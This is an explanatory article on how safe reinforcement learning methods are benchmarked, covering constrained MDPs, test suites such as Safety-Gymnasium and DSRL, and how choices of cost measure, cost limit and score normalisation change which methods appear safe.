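# How Reporting Choices Change the Apparent Safety of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods

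## How safe reinforcement learning methods are tested

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measured harm under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives one signal, the reward, and tends towards whatever behaviour earns the most of it. The safe version adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm, such as the time a robot spends in a forbidden area or the number of collisions a simulated car has. Researchers test nearly all of these methods in simulators, on shared sets of tasks, and usually summarise the results as a few averages per method.

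The agent is the learning program, and its policy is the rule, today a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. An environment is a task together with its simulated world. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the simulator stops it. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, and the cost is the total of the harm signal in that episode. A run is one training of one method on one environment with one random seed, the number that fixes the run's randomness. Changing the seed changes the result, sometimes by a lot.

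### Reward under a cost limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that launched the test suite of the same name, explains the second signal with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains the best policy. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), adds that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right fine. If the fine is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

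The mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average over endlessly many episodes, and C(π) for its expected cost. The problem is then to

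maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The limit d applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some of its episodes far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) focuses on this problem. The formula also doesn't favour policies whose expected cost is below d. If the limit is 25, policies with expected costs of 5 and 25 both satisfy it, and only their returns separate them. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing cost no longer makes a system usefully safer.

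In the PointGoal1 environment, for example, a small robot moves about a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It must reach a marked circle, at which point it earns a bonus and the simulator places a new goal somewhere else. At every step, it also earns a reward proportional to how much closer it has come to the goal, or loses reward if it has moved away. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a page of the documentation for the current version, the floor also holds eight hazards and one vase, and the vase carries no cost. The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, but it incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside. The simulator reshuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so memorising a route does not help.

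Episodes last 1,000 steps and the usual cost limit is d = 25, which allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in hazards on average. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an agent that ignores cost reaches a return of 26.3 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 48.2, nearly twice the limit.

### The methods

That agent used PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) are the standard unconstrained methods in these comparisons. Both limit how much each update can change the policy, and neither accounts for cost. Researchers include them to show that an environment is not safe by default, and often report other methods' results relative to PPO's.

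Lagrangian methods are the collision fine in mathematical dress. They train the policy to maximise

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, which never drops below zero, is the size of the penalty. While the measured cost exceeds d, λ rises, and when the cost falls below d, λ comes down again. Researchers can attach this mechanism to most existing algorithms, hence names such as PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. On Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% compared with PPO and gave up 45% of the return. The weakness is that λ reacts to harm that has already happened, so cost tends to swing around the limit during training. A variant borrows the PID controller from control engineering to damp the swings.

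Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit into each update by solving a small optimisation problem that includes the constraint, so it recalculates the penalty at every step. Projection methods are closely related. PCPO, for instance, first computes an update that improves return, then moves the result to the nearest policy estimated to be within the limit. These methods all rely on approximations that can fail. Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit in nearly all of their environments while the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it, which contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO.

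Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset of recorded episodes and never act in the environment during training, which makes them attractive where trial and error would be dangerous. The simplest, BC-Safe, imitates only the episodes that stayed within the cost limit. Others, such as CPQ and BCQ-Lag, learn to predict the future reward and cost of each action and use those predictions to choose what to do. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the predictive methods erratic. An agent that underestimates cost takes too many risks, and one that overestimates it hardly attempts the task. Neither collects new experience that would correct the error.

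### The test suites

Safety Gym was the first widely shared set of environments for testing safe reinforcement learning. OpenAI released it in November 2019 with three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two levels of difficulty, which combine into 18 environments with constraints. Nine more environments have no hazards and are for debugging. OpenAI has since stopped maintaining Safety Gym. The README, as copied in *Safety Gym* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists its status as "Archive".

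Ji and colleagues at Peking University built Safety-Gymnasium as a successor to Safety Gym, partly because Safety Gym's interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo lost support after 2021. They kept the old robots and tasks, adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them oscillating, and added new robots, speed-limit tasks, camera input and settings with several agents. They also published SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms to run on the suite. A second library, *OmniSafe*, has many of the same developers and covers a wider range of methods, including offline ones. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present it as a replacement for the code OpenAI released in 2019 and never updated.

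The standard test suite for offline methods is DSRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced. It holds more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from the similar suite Bullet-Safety-Gym, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. To produce the data, Liu and colleagues trained agents under many cost limits, pooled the episodes, and thinned out those with nearly identical return and cost.

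Safety-Gymnasium and DSRL are both in regular use in 2026. *SGPC* (2026) tests two new methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and Tetteh and Fleming also use that suite. For offline methods, *DexDICE* (2026) covers all 38 tasks in a re-curated version of DSRL. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also take their tasks from DSRL.

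The evidence for OmniSafe is weaker. Its developers still featured it on PKU-Alignment's project page in July 2026, and *OmniPiano* (2026) lists it among the field's standard tools, but a citation is less convincing than an experiment. Safety-Gymnasium may be starting to become outdated. As of June 2026, its developers had not changed the code for over a year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium*. Newer suites such as *CRAX* (2026), which adds limits on height and on which limbs may touch the ground, could eventually replace it.

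### Safety Gym's measures and ranking rule

The original Safety Gym environments have mostly given way to their successors, but the evaluation scheme that Ray and colleagues published with them is still a useful baseline. It has three measures:

- the average return per episode of the final policy;
- the average cost per episode of the final policy;
- the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by all the training steps.

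Cost rate, the least familiar of these measures, is the average cost per step over all of training. It includes harm done during training, which the final policy's cost leaves out and which would matter a great deal if the training took place in the real world. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. Ray and colleagues call the choice of this measure "potentially controversial" and concede that a very long run can dilute a dangerous beginning, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The measure doesn't apply to offline methods, because their agents don't act in the environment until training is over.

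Under the ranking rule, every agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet the limit after equal amounts of training, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule does not rank them.

Under this severe rule, a robot that never moves, and so never enters a hazard, ranks above one that earns a return of 25 at a cost of 26. Ray and colleagues offer it as one of several reasonable rules, and for averages over many environments they relax it to accept a violation "within noise of zero". An agent's ranking still drops sharply once its cost passes the limit, and small differences in how someone trains or measures the agent can put it over.

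Two papers tested TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and got opposite results on which one meets the limit. Their reported numbers don't explain why. Ji and colleagues report a return of 19.0 and a cost of 22.9 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and 20.5 and 27.4 for CPO, so only TRPO-Lagrangian meets the limit. Tetteh and Fleming report 25.7 and 47 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and 2.9 and 19 for CPO, so only CPO meets it, though it barely does the task.

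### What a results table leaves out

Suppose a paper compares PPO with three safe methods on four environments, sets the limit at 25, and reports the following averages. The figures are invented.

| Method | Return (PPO = 1) | Cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 60 | 0.062 |
| Method A | 0.72 | 24 | 0.041 |
| Method B | 0.55 | 19 | 0.024 |
| Method C | 0.81 | 27 | 0.029 |

PPO and Method C break the limit and rank last. A has a higher return than B but a worse cost rate, so the rule doesn't rank either above the other, and A's inventors could fairly call it the highest-scoring safe method. Much of that success depends on the limit, because A would fail at 20, and at 30 C would pass and beat A on both return and cost rate. Limits in real papers differ by at least this much. *SGPC* uses limits of 25, 15 and 5, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) gives every rival method a limit of 0. The two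 offline papers that share DSRL's driving tasks set limits of 5 and 10, so a policy with an average cost of 7 would fail in one and pass in the other.

A's cost rate of 0.041, shown in the last column, means that it averaged a cost of 41 per episode over the whole of training, well above the limit that its final policy meets. Readers can't learn this from a paper that omits the column, as Ji and colleagues do in their main tables.

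Averaging can also hide costs above the limit. A's cost of 24 could come from costs of 10, 12, 14 and 60 in the four environments, the last of them more than double the limit. This happened with *DexDICE*, whose average cost is within the limit for each of three groups of tasks but whose cost exceeds the limit on seven of the 38 tasks. Averaging across seeds can have the same effect, since three runs with costs of 5, 8 and 59 also average 24. The table also doesn't show whether the researchers tried a fifth environment and dropped it.

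Tuning and training length are even harder to see. A's developers may have tried a hundred settings for their own method but run C with its default settings. C exceeds the limit by only 2, so tuning might have closed the gap. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned readers not to treat the results as the best each could do. They also trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. When training stops can determine whether a method appears to meet the limit, especially a Lagrangian method, because its cost may still be swinging around the limit. The cost might be 24 at the last measurement but 30 a few updates earlier.

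## Choosing what to measure as safety

Most papers judge a trained policy by whether its mean cost per episode is within the limit. Suppose a researcher runs a policy for 100 episodes under a limit of 25. Ninety episodes cost 10 each and the other ten cost 150 each. The mean is

(90 × 10 + 10 × 150) / 100 = 24,

so the policy passes, although one episode in ten costs six times the limit.

The mean cost determines the total over many episodes but only loosely constrains how that total is spread among them. A policy with a mean cost of 24 will accumulate about 24,000 units of cost in 1,000 episodes, but up to 16% of episodes could cost 150, or nearly 96% could slightly exceed the limit of 25. The policy in the example meets the limit because low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. The ninety low-cost episodes fall short of the limit by 1,350 in total, and the ten high-cost ones exceed it by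 1,250. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) prevents the same kind of offsetting between successive policies in training by counting overshoots and ignoring shortfalls.

### Measuring the worst episodes

The simplest alternative is the violation rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, which is 10% here. A related measure is the quantile, the cost that a chosen share of episodes does not exceed. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed it often in individual episodes, so they constrain a high quantile instead. The result can depend heavily on the quantile chosen. In the example, the 90% quantile is 10, which is further below the limit than the mean, but the 91% quantile is 150, which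 is above it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less sensitive to the exact level, because it averages everything in the tail. CVaR at 10% is the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes. If C₁ is the cheapest of 100 episodes and C₁₀₀ the most expensive, the estimate is

CVaR = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10,

which is 150 in the example. Some papers name the measure by the share they leave out, so that "CVaR at 95%" means the average of the worst 5%.

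Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at 10%, the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes, is within the cost limit. Every tail-safe policy also passes on the mean, since the mean cost of the worst tenth can't be lower than the mean over all episodes. Some of its episodes may still exceed the limit. CVaR at 10% is at most ten times the mean, and it is that high only when the worst tenth of episodes accounts for all the cost.

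### How often the tail changes the verdict

In their October 2026 study, Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a limit of 25. The algorithms were CPO, FOCOPS (a related method), and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience). The tasks were PointGoal1, the more crowded PointGoal2, and PointButton1, in which the robot presses buttons. They covered nine of the fifteen combinations of algorithm and task, with one to four runs each, and tested every final policy for 100 episodes on new layouts. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

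| Method | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
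| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

All nine results fail in the tail, and eight also fail on the mean. The ninth, CPO on PointGoal1, passes on the mean but has a return of only 2.9.

A second experiment added two more such cases, both on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled for the study, had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the highest CVaR possible with that mean, so 90% of episodes had almost no cost. Both methods had returns of about zero. These three cases are the only averages in the study that pass on mean cost but fail on CVaR. In all three the robot hardly does the task, so a reader who checked the return would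 already have had doubts about the results.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) evaluated 175 individual policies from seven methods on five tasks. Of these, 18, or about one in ten, had a mean cost within the limit but exceeded it in the tail. The test was designed to bring out this problem by replacing the simulators' own costs with a small cost for large actions plus an occasional spike. Each policy was run for only 20 episodes, so the "worst 5%" is the single episode with the highest cost.

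### When the tail can be brought under the limit

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- pursuing reward only where a learned predictor judges that the agent can stay safe;
- showing the agent how much of the cost limit it has left, and penalising it once it has overspent;
- setting the Lagrangian penalty by the worst recent episodes instead of the average;
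- predicting a range of future costs for each action and penalising the upper end.

All four failed in the same way, with return falling towards zero as the penalties grew while CVaR stayed above about 130. None of the 17 policies evaluated in full on PointGoal1, including one with no constraint, was tail-safe.

Results were much better on speed-limit tasks, in which a simulated animal or walking robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a set speed. OQ-SAC, which combines the penalty on the upper end of predicted costs with optimistic exploration, was tail-safe in every run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, one run in five narrowly missed being tail-safe, with a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC earned a reward of 2,868 with zero cost, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,146 with a mean cost of 548.

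Tail safety doesn't depend on using the full OQ-SAC method. When Tetteh and Fleming removed either of its two main components, it remained tail-safe on both tasks where they tried this. Older methods could also be tail-safe when trained to a stricter limit than the one used in evaluation. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian trained to a limit of 5 had a CVaR of zero and a return of 1,319, higher than OQ-SAC's 877, although that was a single run.

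Tetteh and Fleming argue that a method can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all its HalfCheetah episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes received almost no reward, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes combined safety with a high return. The explanation fits all eight tasks, but every success was on a speed-limit task and every failure on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

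One experiment varied the number of hazards within a single task, PointGoal1, with one run at each setting. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The agent trained with two hazards did not fit this pattern. It never learned the task, and its CVaR was 116 even though 94% of its episodes stayed within the limit. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence about how severe the violations are.

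### How long and how far

CVaR still reduces each episode to a sum. In PointGoal1, a robot can reach a cost of 24 by clipping twelve hazards for two steps each or by sitting in one hazard for 24 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculate it from the batches of episodes that an algorithm collects during training:

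1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Take the largest of these values in each batch.
3. Average over the batches, or over only the worst of them.

In one example, two paths have similar total cost, but their longest unsafe stretches are 8 steps and 3 steps. Dividing total cost by episode length also helps when episodes can end early, since a robot that soon falls over has little time to accumulate cost.

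The Circle2D test environment rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a forbidden disc. On its hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that constrains CVaR, had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, WCSAC's longest violations took up about half an episode, compared with about a fifth for CPO (EMCC of 0.50 and 0.20). The real gap is probably larger, because EMCC uses the longest violation in each batch. CPO's batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's held one, which tends to raise CPO's score.

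EMCC describes safety during training, not the safety of the final policy. CPO had a better EMCC than WCSAC, but its final policy had a mean cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had a mean cost of 0.01. An unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.19 late in training because it took the shortest route through the disc, incurring a cost of 9 in every episode. Eckel and colleagues therefore read EMCC together with the cost curve. Researchers could also measure the longest unsafe stretch in the final policy's episodes, which would better suit claims about deployment.

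The type of harm determines whether one long violation is worse than several short ones. For overheating, duration matters most, but twelve separate collisions are probably worse than one long scrape.

The size of a violation can matter too. A cost of 1 per unsafe step doesn't distinguish a slight excess from a huge one, so *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also measures how far the plant strays outside its bounds. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures whole episodes, reporting both the violation rate and the average excess among episodes that break the limit. The policy at the start of this section has a violation rate of 10% and an average excess of 125 among those episodes.

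### Low cost through inactivity

A policy can do well on all of these measures by doing nothing. On one navigation task in Hou and colleagues' comparison, WCSAC had the lowest mean cost and the lowest CVaR of seven methods, but its return was −0.01, while the other six had returns between 10 and 25.

Return exposes the problem there, but not always. In a separate study from September 2026, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming extended PPO-Lagrangian with a signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. On the hardest setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive, the new method looked better on both catastrophe rate and return. The catastrophe rate, their term for the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit, fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, and mean return rose from −653 to −468.

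Across all 36 MetaDrive runs, however, runs with lower mean cost had higher mean return, with a correlation of −0.995. The averages for the two methods suggest that the simulator's reward may itself deduct points for crashes, since an extra unit of cost went with a drop in return of roughly four to five and a half points at each of the three difficulty settings. If so, a parked car would have no cost and a return near zero, which is better than −468. Return can't reveal inactivity here because it largely repeats the cost.

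Tetteh and Fleming looked instead for episodes with zero cost and a return below 20, as a car that barely moves would produce. These made up 28.6% of episodes for the CLIP method and 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, and most came from two of the ten seeds. They concluded that passive behaviour might explain part of the improvement. Excluding these episodes from the pooled data gives catastrophe rates of 27.2% for CLIP and 33.3% for PPO-Lagrangian, which shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 6. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of passivity, because the idle cars may have faced easier or harder traffic than the others.

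The study's FormulaOne task, a race track with seven stages, is a more extreme case. In 1,000 episodes from 20 policies, no car completed a stage. Across six methods, average cost and average distance travelled had a correlation of 0.978. Unconstrained PPO drove furthest and had by far the highest cost. Distance doesn't fully explain cost, since four of the methods drove about equally far and their costs still differed by a factor of 2.5. But because no car finished a stage, Tetteh and Fleming declined to treat lower cost as safer driving.

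The returns logged in training did not show how little the cars achieved. One CLIP-based method logged a return of 63.9 on this track, but 63.6 of that was a bonus for images that matched descriptions of good driving.

Measuring task completion directly avoids these problems. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) plots the probability of reaching the goal beside the probability of entering an unsafe state. The share of episodes that both finish the task and stay within the limit is a better measure still, because separate averages don't show whether the same episodes did both.

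### The case for the mean

Researchers have good reasons to report mean cost. CPO and the Lagrangian methods are designed to keep expected cost under a limit, and the mean tests whether they do. It seems unfair to fault them for missing a goal they weren't designed to meet. The mean is also the right measure for harms that add up. *SB-TRPO* generally criticizes positive cost limits but accepts them for wear and resource use.

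The mean also takes fewer episodes to estimate, because it uses all of them, while CVaR at 10% uses one in ten. Gao and colleagues point out that extreme episodes are scarce, so estimates of the tail vary widely.

The first argument is about what makes a fair test of an algorithm. Someone deciding whether to use a policy needs to know how it behaves, regardless of what its designers intended. These concerns needn't conflict, since a designer can train a mean-constrained method to a lower limit, as the Hopper result shows.

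The argument that the mean takes fewer test episodes to estimate than the tail is weaker than it looks, because when a few episodes hold most of the cost, they dominate the mean as well. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and each episode under a policy has a 10% chance of a cost of 150 and otherwise has a cost of 10. The true mean is 24, but about 42% of the time, 100 test episodes will include eleven or more bad ones, which puts the measured mean over the limit. The estimated CVaR exceeds the limit with only two bad episodes, which are almost certain to occur, so the result for the tail is nearly always correct. Neither measure is reliable for much rarer events, since 100 episodes will miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster about 90% of the time.

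Researchers can calculate the tail of the cost distribution from the episode costs they already average, so reporting it takes no extra training and, if there are enough test episodes, no extra simulation.

### Matching the measure to the claim

A workable rule is to first state the safety claim in terms of the harm, then choose a measure that would give a poor result if the claim were false.

| Claim about the final policy | Measure |
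|---|---|
| Total harm over many episodes stays within an allowance | Mean cost |
| Few episodes exceed the limit | Violation rate |
| Even bad episodes are tolerable on average | CVaR, with the tail share stated |
| No violation lasts long | Longest unsafe stretch |
| No violation goes far | Largest distance outside the safe range |
| Violations do not happen | Share of episodes with no cost at all |

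Each safety claim also needs a measure of task completion from the same episodes. The hardest claim to support is safety at every step. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which aims for this, reports the fraction of episodes without a violation, but how much a perfect score shows depends on the number of episodes tested. If a policy has no violations in 100 independent episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

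## Setting the cost limit and normalising the scores

Researchers need a limit to judge a safety measure against, and a common scale to average scores from different environments. On Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues report PPO returns ranging from 0.46 on a box-pushing task to 9,118 on a humanoid running task. In a plain average of PPO-Lagrangian's raw returns, doubling its score on the Swimmer task would count for about as much as a 1% improvement on the humanoid task. Researchers therefore normalise, usually by dividing each score by a reference score from an agent trained without constraints. They choose both the limit and the reference, and either choice can change which method looks best.

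### Three ways to normalise

Write R and C for a method's mean return and mean cost per episode, R₀ and C₀ for the same scores of unconstrained PPO, and d for the cost limit. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns on record for a task. The three main test suites then use these formulas:

| Suite | Normalised return | Normalised cost or violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | R / R₀ | max(0, C − d) / (C₀ − d) |
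| Safety-Gymnasium | R / R₀ | C / d |
| DSRL | (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) | C / d |

Safety Gym normalises cost as a "normalised violation", which counts only the excess over the limit and divides it by PPO's excess. Ray and colleagues also divide the cost rate by PPO's cost rate. They averaged PPO's return and cost over the last five epochs of training to reduce noise, and took its cost rate from the final epoch. To avoid dividing by zero, they set a minimum of one millionth for the denominator of the normalised violation. The formula is useful only where PPO breaks the limit, because otherwise an excess of one unit would score a million.

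The other two suites use normalised cost, which is the cost divided by the limit, so any value above 1 is a violation. Liu and colleagues add a small constant to both the cost and the limit to avoid dividing by zero when the limit is zero. The result then depends heavily on the constant. A cost of 5 under a limit of zero becomes 51 if the constant is 0.1 and 501 if it is 0.01. Raw cost is clearer when the limit is zero.

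DSRL normalises returns so that the lowest recorded return is 0 and the highest is 1, but policies can score outside this range. Two methods scored −1.01 on the Ant speed-limit task, about as far below the lowest recorded return as the highest is above it.

### A reckless reference makes violations look small

Suppose the limit is 25 and a method's cost is 35. Its normalised cost is 35/25 = 1.4, whatever PPO does. Its normalised violation is

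(35 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.40

if PPO's cost is 50, but

(35 − 25) / (200 − 25) = 0.057

if PPO's cost is 200. The policy does the same harm in both cases, and only the agent it is compared with has changed.

Reference costs do differ this much. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results in the library's documentation, lists results for several unconstrained algorithms on PointGoal1. TRPO, PPO and the basic policy gradient method reach returns between 25 and 28, but their costs are 46, 56 and 201. A safe method with a cost of 35 would have a normalised violation of 0.48 against TRPO, 0.33 against PPO and 0.057 against policy gradient.

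The reference also varies between environments. Ji and colleagues report PPO costs of 32.7 on DoggoPush1 and 398.8 on CarButton1. A cost of 35 would give a normalised violation of 1.30 on DoggoPush1 and 0.027 on CarButton1, nearly a fifty-fold difference.

This can reverse the order of two violations. CPO's cost was 27.4 on PointGoal1 and 43.7 on CarButton1, giving normalised costs of 1.10 and 1.75, so CarButton1 was the worse failure. But its normalised violations were 0.11 on PointGoal1 and 0.05 on CarButton1, because PPO's cost was much higher on CarButton1. In an average of normalised violations, the smaller overshoot would count for about twice as much as the larger one.

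Dividing the cost rate by PPO's causes a similar problem. A raw cost rate of 0.025, which just meets the limit of 25, becomes 0.5 if PPO's cost rate is 0.05, but 0.125 if PPO's is 0.2. Ray and colleagues report an average normalised cost rate of 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian across all 18 environments. Without PPO's raw cost rates, a reader can't tell whether TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average during training.

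Normalised violation shows how much of PPO's excess cost a method removes, so it describes an algorithm's progress fairly. It also treats every cost below the limit as zero, so a very cautious policy in one environment can't offset a dangerous one in another. But it is a poor measure of whether a policy is safe enough to use, because ten extra units of harm are just as harmful when PPO would have caused hundreds.

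### A weak reference inflates returns

Ji and colleagues report a normalised return of 5.30 for RCPO (reward constrained policy optimisation, a Lagrangian method) on the box-pushing task PointPush1. RCPO also met the cost limit, with a normalised cost of 0.94. Taken at face value, the return means that RCPO did the task more than five times as well as an agent that was free to ignore safety.

PPO was a weak reference on this task. Its raw return was only 0.82, while RCPO's was 4.35, and CPO and CUP (a projection method) also earned more than twice PPO's return. In principle, an unconstrained agent can do at least as well as any constrained one, because it can follow the same policy, so PPO had evidently learned the task badly.

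RCPO did have a real lead, with a raw return more than twice that of the next best method. Luck may have contributed, because TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative that Ji and colleagues ran with the same listed settings, had a return of 0.70. But PPO's low score turned a lead of a few points into a normalised return of 5.30.

That one score changes the ranking over all 20 navigation tasks in the table. The first two columns below are averages of the published normalised returns. The third shows the result if PPO had matched RCPO's return of 4.35 on PointPush1 and every other result had stayed the same.

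| Method | All 20 tasks | Without PointPush1 | With a PPO return of 4.35 on PointPush1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

RCPO moves from first to last of the three and TRPO-Lagrangian from last to first, although the behaviour of the safe methods has not changed. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that when researchers average ratios, using a different algorithm in the denominator can change the ranking.

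This happens because dividing by a small PPO return magnifies every difference. One extra point of return adds 1.22 to a method's normalised score on PointPush1, where PPO scored 0.82, but only 0.012 on AntGoal1, where PPO scored 82. PPO's returns on the five pushing tasks among the 20 were all below 1.2, so small differences there can outweigh large ones elsewhere. PPO is also a doubtful reference on tasks other than PointPush1, since at least one safe method beat it on five of the 20.

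One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. Changing the reference then multiplies every method's average by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. But the geometric mean needs positive scores, and RCPO's returns on two of the 20 tasks were negative. Jordan and colleagues add that it does not fix other weaknesses of ratios, including their dependence on where a task's scores start. If a simulator gave every agent an extra 1,000 points per episode, a method with half of PPO's return of 1,000 would go from 0.5 to 0.75 without performing any better.

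DSRL's formula avoids that last problem, because adding the same amount to all returns leaves the normalised score unchanged. It also doesn't require a well-trained PPO agent. But it depends on the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data, and the highest may come from an episode that broke the cost limit. A safe policy that scores 0.5 might therefore be close to the best possible safe score or far below it.

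Jordan and colleagues propose using performance percentiles instead. In the simplest form, a run's score is the share of a reference algorithm's runs that did no better. The full version uses a weighted mixture of all the algorithms in the comparison as the reference. No score can exceed 1, so a single weak reference can't produce a score like 5.30. However, the method needs a good estimate of how results vary between runs. Jordan and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 runs per algorithm on a simple task, while safe reinforcement learning papers often have three to ten. Percentiles also discard the size of a difference, which matters for cost because exceeding a limit by 5 is very different from exceeding it by 500.

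### The same reference algorithm can give different scores

Naming PPO as the reference doesn't settle what the reference score is. OmniSafe publishes two tables with PPO results on the Ant speed-limit task. One compares its unconstrained algorithms with those of two other libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The other gives returns and costs for all of its algorithms, and includes a return of 3,262 for PPO-Lagrangian. The normalised value of that return depends on which PPO result goes in the denominator:

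| PPO reference on the Ant task | PPO's return | PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, full results | 5,978 | 0.55 |
| OmniSafe, library comparison | 4,296 | 0.76 |
| Tianshou | 2,607 | 1.25 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 1,781 | 1.83 |

A reader could conclude that safety reduces PPO-Lagrangian's return by nearly half, by a quarter, or not at all. The gap is even larger for the humanoid. PPO scored 9,116 in OmniSafe's full results and 1,106 in its library comparison, so dividing PPO-Lagrangian's return of 6,624 by PPO's gives either 0.73 or 5.99.

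Training length probably explains most of the difference between OmniSafe's two tables. The full results come from agents trained for 10 million steps. The library comparison has no stated training length, but the same page gives settings for runs of 1 million steps and shows training curves for both lengths. All four unconstrained algorithms scored lower in the library comparison on both Ant and the humanoid, as expected after less training, and a single unlucky batch of PPO runs wouldn't explain that. PPO did slightly better on Hopper in the library comparison (2,680 against 2,337), but results on that task vary a lot between runs. The environments have the same names and version numbers in both tables, so a change of task is an unlikely cause.

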